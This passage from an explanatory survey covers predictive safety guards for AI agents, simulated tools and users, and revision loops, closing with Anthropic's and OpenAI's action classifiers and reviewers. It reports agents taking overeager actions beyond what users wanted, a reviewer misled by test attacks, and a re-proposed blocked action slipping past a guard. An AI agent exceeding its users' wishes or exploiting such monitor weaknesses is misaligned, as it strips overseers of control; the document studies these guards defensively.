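A guard can make a forecast without writing it down. Lin, Yu and colleagues point out that SafePred and SafeMCP, another guard that has a language model reason about the future, take a long time over each action. Their own guard, DreamGuard, keeps a running summary of the agent's work in a fixed-length list of numbers. This resembles the predicted moves in SCOPE, but DreamGuard updates its numbers at every step and trains them to represent danger.

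A language model with 4 billion parameters converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into separate lists of 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent network combines these lists with its memory of earlier steps and predicts the state that would follow the action. The predicted state is used to compute two scores, one for a hazard that the action would cause immediately and one for danger that is building up.

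The second score needs a training target for steps that do no damage themselves. For a step $d$ steps before the first hazardous one, the target is

$$y=e^{-(d-1)/1.5}\quad\text{for } d\le 3,$$

and zero for anything earlier. The step immediately before the hazard gets a target of 1, the one before that 0.51, and the third 0.26. The guard smooths these scores over recent steps, then combines them with the immediate score. A strong signal from either source is enough to raise an alarm.

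The team set the alarm threshold using the highest combined score from each of a set of safe runs. With 99 such runs and a target of 10% false alarms, the threshold would be the 90th-lowest of these scores. A threshold based on the scores of single steps would stop far too many long runs.

For the main test, the team trained DreamGuard on one part of SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and tested it on another part. It flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones, which would fit 26 of 27 and 1 of 27. On three other collections, with the same thresholds and no further training, it flagged between 74.2% and 77.2% of unsafe runs. It also flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs, so a threshold that gives few false alarms on one kind of work evidently doesn't guarantee the same rate on another.

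DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took between 7.3 and 19.4 seconds in the same tests. SafePred also caught only 37.0% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and flagged 44.4% of the safe ones, far worse than its results on OS-Harm and WASP would suggest. However, a rival team adapted SafePred for this comparison, and DreamGuard had been trained on similar runs, so the gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in speed.

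Predicting the next state seems to help. When the guard scored the state before the action instead of the predicted next state, it caught about as many unsafe runs in the ASSE-Security collection (76.1% instead of 77.2%) but raised false alarms on 25.4% of safe ones instead of 9.8%. This is unusually clear evidence for predicting the next state, because the rest of the recurrent model stayed the same.

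There is less evidence that DreamGuard gives reliable early warnings. On SafetyDrift, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead. But its training target is zero for hazards more than three steps ahead, so some of the warnings counted as successes must have come at steps where the target was zero. RECAST's early alarms in conversations had the same problem. The comparison with other guards is also uneven, because most of their early-intervention percentages are consistent with a set of 31 unsafe runs, while DreamGuard's is consistent with 27.

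The team's own example of accumulating risk doesn't show an early warning. An agent has to replace a vulnerable Python package. It reads the list of packages, a security report and the deployment settings, then searches the code. The risk score rises to 0.34 early on, falls to 0.007 just before the hazardous step, a request to an outside website, and jumps to 0.92 when the agent proposes it. The guard stops the request in time, which is what an operator needs, but a reactive guard could have done the same.

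In a live test with 100 tasks, a GPT-5.1 agent called simulated tools while different guards checked its actions. The agent avoided harm in 35 of the 48 unsafe tasks with DreamGuard, 32 with the reactive guard TS-Guard, and 9 with no guard. It completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either guard and 49 without one.

### Calculating the probability from past runs

None of these guards gives a probability traceable to observed events. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), called Pro2Guard in an earlier version, calculates one from a *Markov chain*, a model with a limited number of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other.

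They use the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A simplified version needs three states:

- Away: the stove is on and the robot is out of the kitchen, within the ten minutes.
- Safe: the robot has come back and turned the stove off.
- Unsafe: the ten minutes have passed.

Suppose earlier runs contain 20 steps that began in Away (the numbers are invented). The robot was still away after 12 of them, had returned after 6 and had passed the limit after 2. The estimated probabilities are therefore 60%, 30% and 10%. If $x$ is the probability of ever reaching Unsafe from Away, then

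$$x = 0.1 + 0.6x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.1}{0.4}=25\%.$$

The 10% is the chance of passing the limit at the next step. The second term covers the case where the robot is still away and faces the same risk again. The guard intervenes if the probability of staying safe, here 75%, is below a chosen threshold. It would intervene at a threshold of 90% but not at 50%.

This calculation covers every possible continuation within the chain, so it doesn't miss rare harms the way a small sample of branches does. It can still miss harms that never occurred in the recorded runs. If none of the 20 steps had ended in Unsafe, the estimate would be zero. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues' method can add one imaginary observation to every physically possible transition. The counts of 12, 6 and 2 then become 13, 7 and 3, and $x$ rises to 30%. If the data had no unsafe steps, with counts of, say, 14,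 6 and 0, the corrected estimate would be 12.5%. When data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on this correction.

The chain's predictions also depend only on its current state, so it gives the same 25% for a robot that left a moment ago as for one that left nine minutes ago. The published version of the stove example has this weakness too, because it records only whether the limit has passed. A developer could add a state for every minute, but would then have far fewer observations of each state.

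Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated household, with a GPT-4o-mini agent and 30 recorded runs per task. If the guard stops the agent whenever the predicted safety is too low, the results also show how well it separates good runs from bad ones. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, treat the fall in unsafe runs as risk recall and the fall in completed tasks as the false alarm rate.

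| Threshold for stopping | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Risk recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |

At the strictest setting, the guard prevents almost all unsafe runs, mainly by stopping almost every run. The numbers in the last two columns would be equal if the guard stopped runs at random, and they are fairly close. The results were much better when the guard gave the agent a written warning instead of stopping it. At a threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 14.1% and the agent still completed 47.7% of the tasks. Most of the warnings may be unnecessary, but they do much less harm than unnecessary stops.

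A second test used Apollo, a driving system that doesn't rely on a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. At a threshold of 0.7, the guard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would be too late for a driver to use.

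The paper also describes a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the estimate is within a chosen distance of the true probability at a chosen level of confidence. The driving monitors would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues used 30, and they acknowledge that their tested monitors don't have the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the states capture everything relevant to the risk, which no number of runs can ensure. The paper calls the predicted collision risks well calibrated, but its tests measure warning times and false alarms, not whether a collision follows about 47% of the time when the monitor gives a risk of 47%.

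### What each guard would need to catch the Python upgrade

| Guard | What it predicts | What it would need | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The consequences, in words | A language model that has learned how other programs depend on the system's Python | 7 to 19 seconds in the tests by Lin, Yu and colleagues |
| VANGUARD | The agent's next steps, in words, then a verdict | Similar dependencies in its simulated training runs | Long enough to write a summary and a verdict |
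| DreamGuard | A state and two risk scores | Similar runs with the hazardous step labelled | About 0.025 seconds |
| ProbGuard | The probability of an unsafe state | A state for "system Python replaced", and past runs that reached it | Under 0.05 seconds in the household tests |

SafePred is the slowest, but it has the best chance of predicting damage that nobody has recorded, because it uses a large language model trained on a lot of text about how software breaks. ProbGuard is very fast and its reasoning is easy to check, but someone has to think of each danger in advance. That suits a robot with one stove and a few rules, but a general-purpose computer can fail in too many ways for anyone to define a state for each.

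An operator could run a fast guard on every action and a slow one only when the fast guard's score is high, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier. The fast guard would then have to catch most of the dangerous actions, and it is weakest on unfamiliar ones. A cautious operator might also run the slow guard on every action that is hard to undo, whatever its score. Even an accurate forecast doesn't determine what the agent should do next, and Zhao and colleagues found that prediction can fail to make agents safer overall.

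### Simulating the tools themselves

All of these guards predict what an action would do before it happens. A developer can instead let the agent carry out the whole task with simulated tools, so that nothing real changes. A *tool simulator* receives the agent's command and invents a reply like the one the real tool would have given. Developers can therefore test an agent on a banking service or a power grid without access to either. ToolEmu (2023) is an early and influential example, with 144 test tasks.

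Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAgent*, use simulated tools to train the agent itself. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a set of tools and a type of harm, such as a privacy breach, and writes a user request that could lead to it.
2. The agent works on the request while GPT-4o invents the tools' replies. This continues until a judge, also GPT-4o, marks an action as unsafe.
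3. Another model explains the danger, and the agent tries again until the judge accepts its action or it runs out of attempts.
4. The accepted actions become training examples.

The simulated replies are essential because many requests are dangerous only in certain circumstances. For example, posting the contents of a text file is harmless unless the file contains private information. The simulator can put private information in the file, which the agent then has to notice.

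The team trained four open models and tested them on 50 risky situations derived from ToolEmu's tasks. The models acted safely in 20% to 36% of the situations before training and in 58% to 78% afterwards. Adding safety requirements to the prompt had raised the figures by only 2 to 8 points. The best commercial model without this training, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 38%. Like chatbots trained on simulated futures, the trained agent needs no extra time for checks during use, but the operator gets no forecast of what a particular action would do.

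These results depend on GPT-4o, which both simulates the tools' replies and judges the actions during training. If it wrongly predicts that a command keeps a backup copy, the simulated reply will show that the backup exists and the judge will approve the command. Using a second model as the judge would help only if it didn't make the same mistake. For ordinary software, a developer can check what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the machine. This is harder when the tool belongs to another company, or when its effects depend on what other people do.

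Zhou and colleagues also deliberately look for simulated requests and replies that make an unsafe action as likely as possible, because these provide the most useful training examples. An agent that fails in 42% of such situations might fail in one real task out of a thousand, or in far fewer. To estimate the real rate, a developer needs a simulator that also reproduces the thousands of replies in which nothing goes wrong. OpenAI built its tool simulator to forecast how a new model would behave in ordinary use.

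## Testing simulated users against real people

Developers can check simulated users only by comparing them with what real people did in similar conversations, because they can't make a disposable copy of a user as they can of a machine when checking a tool simulator. Simulated and real behavior can match in three ways.

A simulated user can match real people in three ways. It can write like them, with short messages and typing errors. It can react like them, for instance by objecting when the chatbot contradicts it. And it can lead the developer to the same decision about a candidate response as real users would, whether that is choosing between A and B or blocking A. A simulated user may match real people in one of these ways but not another. It may thank the chatbot in three flawless paragraphs and still stay off the medicine as often as real people do. If it types "ok thx" but always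 calls the doctor, it would sound real, but the developer would miss the danger of A.

### What 451 people did differently

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each of the 165 tasks gives a customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customers instead, in three groups that each covered all the tasks. They also had 31 models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

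The team's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: the customer's style, how they give out information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several simple measurements. If $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the value for people, the score for one measurement is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

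GPT-4o, for example, used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth score depends on whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. For the last score, the model fills in the survey that people completed after each conversation, and the team compares the ratings.

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction to errors | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
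|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B, trained on real users' messages | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

GPT-4o sounds very different from a real customer, but the gap between the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people is only slightly larger than the gap between its success rates with different groups of people. The index, though, still gives a score of 90 when the average error in success rates is 10 percentage points, and an estimate with that much error would be useless for telling a 3% risk from a 0.5% risk.

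In the transcripts, people wrote shorter messages than GPT-4o did as a simulated user. In the air purifier task, one person answered a request for their details with just a name and postcode, later said they weren't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave its explanations in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more, while several simulators politely suggested another approach when the agent made a mistake.

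With real people as users, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, succeeding in as many as 77.8%. It succeeded in fewer than 63.6% with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but the team attributes this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

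The models were also too positive in the survey. On a three-point scale for whether the agent felt human, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. τ-bench's own measure of success, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, also agreed poorly with people. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. So a developer can have realistic simulated users and still get a misleading forecast if the definition of a bad ending is wrong.

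Telling a model to be more difficult did not fix the problem. The team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 7% before the change and 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

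The people in this study were also playing a role, so they had no real refund or flight at stake. The team discarded conversations that a language model flagged for failure to follow the instructions or careless survey answers. This filtering was reasonable, but it may have removed some of the confusing behaviour that an agent encounters in real use. If so, the gap is larger than the study found.

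Tests with simulated users can overstate or understate how well an agent does with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of this second gap is probably chance, because the team chose those tasks for having five failures, and a task with a true success rate of 30% would produce five failures in a row about one time in six.

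Averaged over levels of difficulty, simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A risk forecast based on simulated users could therefore look accurate overall but be much less accurate for some groups.

### What this could do to a risk forecast

These studies measured success in customer service, not harm, so applying them to risk forecasts is an inference. Simulators under-represent people who are frustrated and ignore advice, describe their situation ambiguously, or repeat a request until the chatbot gives in, and harm may be most likely with these users. Suppose they make up 20% of real users and come to harm 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The true risk is then 1.4%. If only 5% of the simulated users behave this way, the forecast is about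 0.7%, half the true figure.

The bias could also distort the choice between A and B. B asks which medicine the user stopped, and that helps only if the user answers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations and found that simulated customers kept deliberating after a sales pitch 75% of the time, while real customers did so 45% of the time. If simulated patients are equally reluctant to leave, they will answer B's question too often, and B will look safer than it is.

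In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulators repeat the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 fields. The simulated users tended to reveal more about themselves and gave much more praise. Suppose a chatbot has agreed with a user's decision about their tablets. A simulated user who then volunteers that the tablets were for epilepsy gives the chatbot a chance to correct itself, but a real user may never mention it, so the test could make the chatbot's first response look safer than it is. In conversations about general health, what the simulated users seemed to know was also a weak match for what real users seemed to know, which was richer and more specific.

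A developer could deliberately simulate the missing users. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated search for simulated users who are difficult but still pursue their original goal. This would reveal how a reply fails, but a risk estimate again depends on how common such users are.

### Why a biased simulator can still rank candidates

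In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine chatbots on mathematics problems or documents such as letters and blog posts. The people rated each chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same chatbots, and another instance of GPT-4o gave the ratings.

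The best simulators received a profile of a real user, which a language model had extracted from that person's conversation. A profile could include what the person knew about the problem, what kind of document they wanted, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A profile of the person's interaction style worked best for mathematics, while the full profile worked best for documents.

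The team compared the simulated and human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each chatbot at each level of difficulty or with each type of document. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost more than 5 dollars.

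Even the simulator without a profile ordered the groups moderately well, although it wrote 90 words per message in the mathematics task and people wrote 16. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the ratings rather than the simulated users. When GPT-4o rated the real mathematics conversations, its correlation with people was 0.83, only slightly above the 0.77 for simulated ones. The gap was larger for documents, with 0.89 for real conversations and 0.70 for simulated ones.

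This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. If cooperative users make every agent succeed 14 percentage points more often, every success rate is too high but the ranking is still correct. Similarly, suppose a simulator underestimates every risk of harm by half, so that A's 3% becomes 1.5% and B's 0.5% becomes 0.25%. A developer choosing between them would still pick B, but a guard with a blocking threshold of 2% would let A through.

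The simulators also had different information. τ-bench gives a simulator a task description, while Dou and colleagues gave theirs details of how a person had behaved in the conversation it was meant to reproduce. A developer assessing a reply to a new user has only the conversation so far. The correlations also describe averages. When two people used the same chatbot on the same document topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases, so a simulator's success at ranking chatbots is much weaker evidence that it can predict how one person will respond to one reply.

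### When the bias favours one reply

A ranking stays correct only if the bias affects all candidates about equally. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang selected 1,777 conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Simulators wrote the user's next message in each conversation, and Huang compared it with the real one. A language model judged whether each message disputed what the chatbot had said.

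| Chatbot's reply | Real users who disputed it | Simulated users who disputed it (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user's position | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorses the user's position | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorses a position judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

This simulator disputed replies that endorsed the user's position as often as replies that challenged it, and it objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong. It would seem fairly realistic to someone who looked only at the replies that challenged the user. In one conversation about black holes, the chatbot endorsed the user's argument. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it fails.

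Reply A is an endorsement of this kind. If staying off the medicine is a mistake, a simulator like this one will often object to A, and the chatbot will correct itself in branches where a real user would have accepted the advice. This would underestimate A's risk more than B's. The size of the effect is uncertain because Huang's result for incorrect positions comes from an unplanned analysis that used another language model to classify positions as incorrect. Telling the simulator to use only knowledge that the user had shown reduced the rate at which it objected to incorrect endorsements from 56.6% to 41.3% in a smaller sample.

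Other simulators had different faults. On 200 of the conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed 50.0% of challenges and 33.0% of endorsements. Both its rates were much too high, but the 17-point difference between them was fairly close to the 12 points for real users in that sample. Claude would therefore be the better choice for comparing two replies, where the difference matters more than the level. Developers have to check whether each simulator reproduces this difference.

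### Training simulators on real conversations

Training a simulator on real messages makes it sound more human, but may not teach it to make the same choices as real people. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulator of the same name, trained on 8,040 real customer-service conversations. In these conversations, a business tries to get the customer to leave contact details, which counts as a conversion.

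The training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate real customers' messages. It then holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant and earns a reward if its interest in the offer ends at the same level as the real customer's, and if it rises and falls in a similar way beforehand. (Another language model had estimated these levels from the real transcripts.)

When the simulator had been trained only by imitation, annotators shown a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But only 12.2% of the simulated customers converted, compared with 51.2% of the real ones. The second stage of training raised conversions to about 50% and reduced the annotators' accuracy to 49.5%. General-purpose models playing the same customers converted between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, and annotators recognised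 the ones they were shown over 98% of the time.

TRACER predicted the right outcome for 79.2% of individual customers, while no general-purpose model exceeded 59%. TRACER's overall rate was right because its errors in each direction cancelled out.

The simulator also ranked assistants much as tests with people did. People played customers in 100 situations with each of seven assistants, and the resulting ranking by conversion rate had a correlation of 0.955 with TRACER's. So training on real conversations can considerably narrow the gap between simulated and real users, at least for an outcome that is common and appears in the transcript. A relapse is uncommon and doesn't appear in the transcript, so a developer would need thousands of conversations with recorded outcomes to train a similar simulator for the medicine question.

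### How errors add up over turns

A simulated user who writes one plausible reply can still go wrong later. Suppose each simulated turn has a 90% chance of being something the real user might have written, and the turns are independent. The chance that all five turns in a branch are plausible is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If each simulated turn has a 90% chance of being plausible, independently of the others, the chance that every turn is plausible falls to 35% over ten turns. To keep that chance at 90% over five turns, each turn would have to be plausible about 98% of the time.

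The effect on a forecast depends on what happens in the other 41% of branches. If A leads to harm in 3% of plausible branches but in none of the implausible ones, perhaps because the simulated user suddenly decides to call a doctor, the estimate falls to 1.8%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the guard would let A through. If the implausible turns instead make conversations more dramatic than real ones, the estimate could be too high.

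Errors in different turns are unlikely to be independent, because an early mistake stays in the conversation. A simulator that wrongly makes the user a nurse will probably keep writing like a nurse. Errors then cluster in fewer branches, so more than 59% of branches contain none, but the affected branches are wrong for most of their length. Not every implausible turn matters, since the outcome for the user may be the same either way.

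*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of whether 90% plausibility per turn is realistic. Its simulator, UserLM-2.0, was trained against a detector that was repeatedly trained to distinguish its conversations from real ones. A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. If every conversation had five independent user turns, those rates would correspond to about 86% and 68% per turn. Validity in this sense isn't quite the same as plausibility, but 90% doesn't look pessimistic given these results.

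Simulating only a few turns ahead limits these errors but misses harm that appears later. Starting from a real conversation also helps, because the simulator then has to generate only the remaining turns.

### A validation procedure

A developer can check a simulator for a particular use by applying Huang's method to whole endings instead of single messages:

1. Set aside real conversations that the simulator has not trained on and whose outcomes somebody has recorded.
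2. Cut each conversation at about its midpoint, just after a reply from the chatbot. Simulate the rest many times with the same version of the chatbot, so that only the user differs.
3. Have one judge grade the real and simulated endings without knowing which are which, and have people check a sample of the grades.
4. Compare the rates of bad endings, both overall and for different groups of users.
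5. Compare the order in which real and simulated users rank the candidate responses.
6. Group the conversations by predicted risk and compare each prediction with what happened.

People may disagree about what counts as a bad ending. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, a chatbot referred a patient with vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care. The evaluators graded this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. If the judge's standard is unclear, the comparison's results will reflect that ambiguity as well as the simulator's errors.

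The ranking of replies is the hardest part to check, because each real user received only one reply. An operator can randomly assign users to two replies, but only if both are acceptable, which rules out testing A on patients. Acceptable replies also tend to have similar risks, so telling them apart takes many users. Distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk takes about 4,700 real users per reply, the same as the number of simulated branches. An option that needs less testing with people, which Zhou and colleagues recommend for comparing agents, is to run the broad comparison with simulators and have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

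For the calibration table, suppose a developer has 2,000 held-out conversations and runs 200 branches from each. The first 100 branches determine the row, and the other 100 provide the prediction. Using the same branches for both would make the simulator look worse than it is, because conversations with no bad endings in the first hundred include some that were merely lucky. The numbers here are invented:

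| Bad endings in the first 100 branches | Conversations | Predicted risk (second 100 branches) | Bad endings expected | Real bad endings | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 0.4% | 5.6 | 14 | 1.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 400 | 2.5% | 10 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 5 to 19 | 150 | 10% | 15 | 24 | 16% |
| 20 or more | 50 | 30% | 15 | 17 | 34% |
| All | 2,000 | 2.3% | 45.6 | 75 | 3.8% |

The real rate rises from row to row, so the simulator puts the conversations in the right order. But it underestimates the risk by at least half in the first two rows, which contain most of the conversations. The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, since 14 bad endings in 1,400 conversations are consistent with true rates of about 0.6% to 1.7%. In the last row, 17 out of 50 is consistent with true rates from 22% to 48%, so the prediction of 30% could be correct.

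If a guard flagged every conversation with at least five bad endings in the first hundred branches, it would catch 41 of the 75 real ones, a risk recall of 55%, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. The developer could lower the cutoff or correct the predictions, for example by treating 2.5% as 5%, and then test the correction on new conversations.

The table becomes less informative as harm becomes rarer. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, about two of the 2,000 conversations would end badly, too few to fill even one row. The developer could add conversations known to have ended badly and weight them to match their real frequency, but this works only for harms that someone has already noticed. The calibration is also specific to the users and the chatbot version in the held-out conversations. SIM-UT based its simulated patients on real conversations and had local teams validate them, but it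 still recommends monitoring after deployment because real conversations are longer and more varied.

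## Acting on the forecast: advice, veto and revision

Even with a well-calibrated forecast, the system must still decide what to do. If reply A has a 3% chance of ending in a relapse, the system can show it, change it or withhold it, and withholding it carries a risk too. A software agent faces the same choice before each action.

### Six things to do with a risky reply

| Option | In the medicine conversation | When it fits | Main cost |
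|---|---|---|---|
| Pick another candidate | Show B instead of A | At least one candidate has an acceptable risk | Drafting and forecasting several replies |
| Rewrite it | Keep A's encouragement, but warn that some medicines are dangerous to stop | One part of the reply causes most of the risk | Another draft and another forecast |
| Ask a question | Find out which medicine it was | A missing fact would change the answer | The user's time, and some users leave |
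| Give a partial answer | Explain that feeling well doesn't always mean being cured, and leave the decision to the doctor | Only some of the requested content is risky | The user may fill the gap from a worse source |
| Hold it for a person | A nurse reads the draft first | The possible harm is severe and the user can wait | Delay and staff time |
| Refuse | C | Every available answer is riskier than no answer | The user still has the problem |

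Picking another candidate reply takes little extra computation if the system has already forecast the outcome of each one, but replies drafted by the same model may share the same fault. Rewriting works for agents as well as chatbots. For example, an agent can install a newer version of Python in a separate folder for one project instead of replacing the version that the whole machine relies on. A rewritten reply or action needs a new forecast, because the old one was for the original version.

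Whether a question is worth asking depends on how many users stay to answer it. Suppose, as before, that all of A's 3% risk falls on the one user in twenty whose medicine is dangerous to stop. Suppose also that B prevents every relapse among users who answer its question, while those who leave without answering do as badly as they would after A. If a share $s$ of users leave, B's risk is $3\%\times s$. With a relapse at 100 points and half a point for the friction of the question, the expected costs are

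$$\text{A}=3.0,\qquad \text{B}=3s+0.5.$$

B is better unless more than five in six users leave. At 10 points per relapse, A loses 0.3 points and B loses at least 0.5, so the question wouldn't be worth asking even if everybody answered it.

### The revision loop

Guards for agents usually combine a refusal with a request for another attempt. Zhao and colleagues set out the loop in a general form:

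1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the agent has used up its budget of checks, the loop ends.
3. The guard forecasts the consequences. If the forecast itself fails, perhaps because a model doesn't respond, a preset rule decides what happens.
4. If the predicted risk is acceptable, the system carries out the action.
5. Otherwise, the guard returns its objections, the agent proposes something else, and the loop starts again.

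Nothing real changes until step 4, so an agent can go through several proposals between two actions. The designer has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Carrying out the last proposal would defeat the purpose of the guard, and stopping may leave the task half done. A predictive safety filter in control engineering avoids this problem because it always has a backup plan from an earlier step. A language-model agent rarely has one, so designers usually have it stop or call a person.

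Without a limit on redrafts, a dangerous proposal will eventually get through by luck. Suppose a chatbot drafts five replies in turn, each with a true risk of 3%. The guard runs 100 branches from each reply and passes it if fewer than 2% end in harm, so at most one branch. Each reply has a 19% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the five passes is 66%. Picking the candidate with the lowest estimated risk out of five has the same problem. If every reply must also pass a second, fresh batch of 100 branches, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 18%.

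The guard can also give advice that the agent cannot follow. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household simulations, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task. A guard that compared each new proposal with the one it had just blocked could have detected that the danger was unchanged.

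### Error rates in shipped products

Anthropic uses a revision loop in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks commands in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but most other actions go through the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. It considers what a command would do, including the contents of any script the command runs, but doesn't simulate later steps, so it is closer to a reactive guard than a predictive one.

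The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about anything the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
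| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, so a better forecast of the consequences would not have prevented these errors. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

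A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends. Retries matter because stopping at the first block would interrupt most long sessions, even though false alarms are rare. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless actions has about an 87% chance of at least one unnecessary block.

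OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on containment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access, while a second agent reviews its requests to act outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three went to the user. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions in artificial test cases, but OpenAI's own test attacks sometimes misled it into approving commands. The sandbox makes a forecast unnecessary for about 93% of the agent's actions, although the agent can still damage files it is allowed to edit.

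Holding risky actions for human review works only if the reviewer reads them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a programming task with an agent, and one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Most testers missed the danger even early in a session, when they rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue lowered that to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

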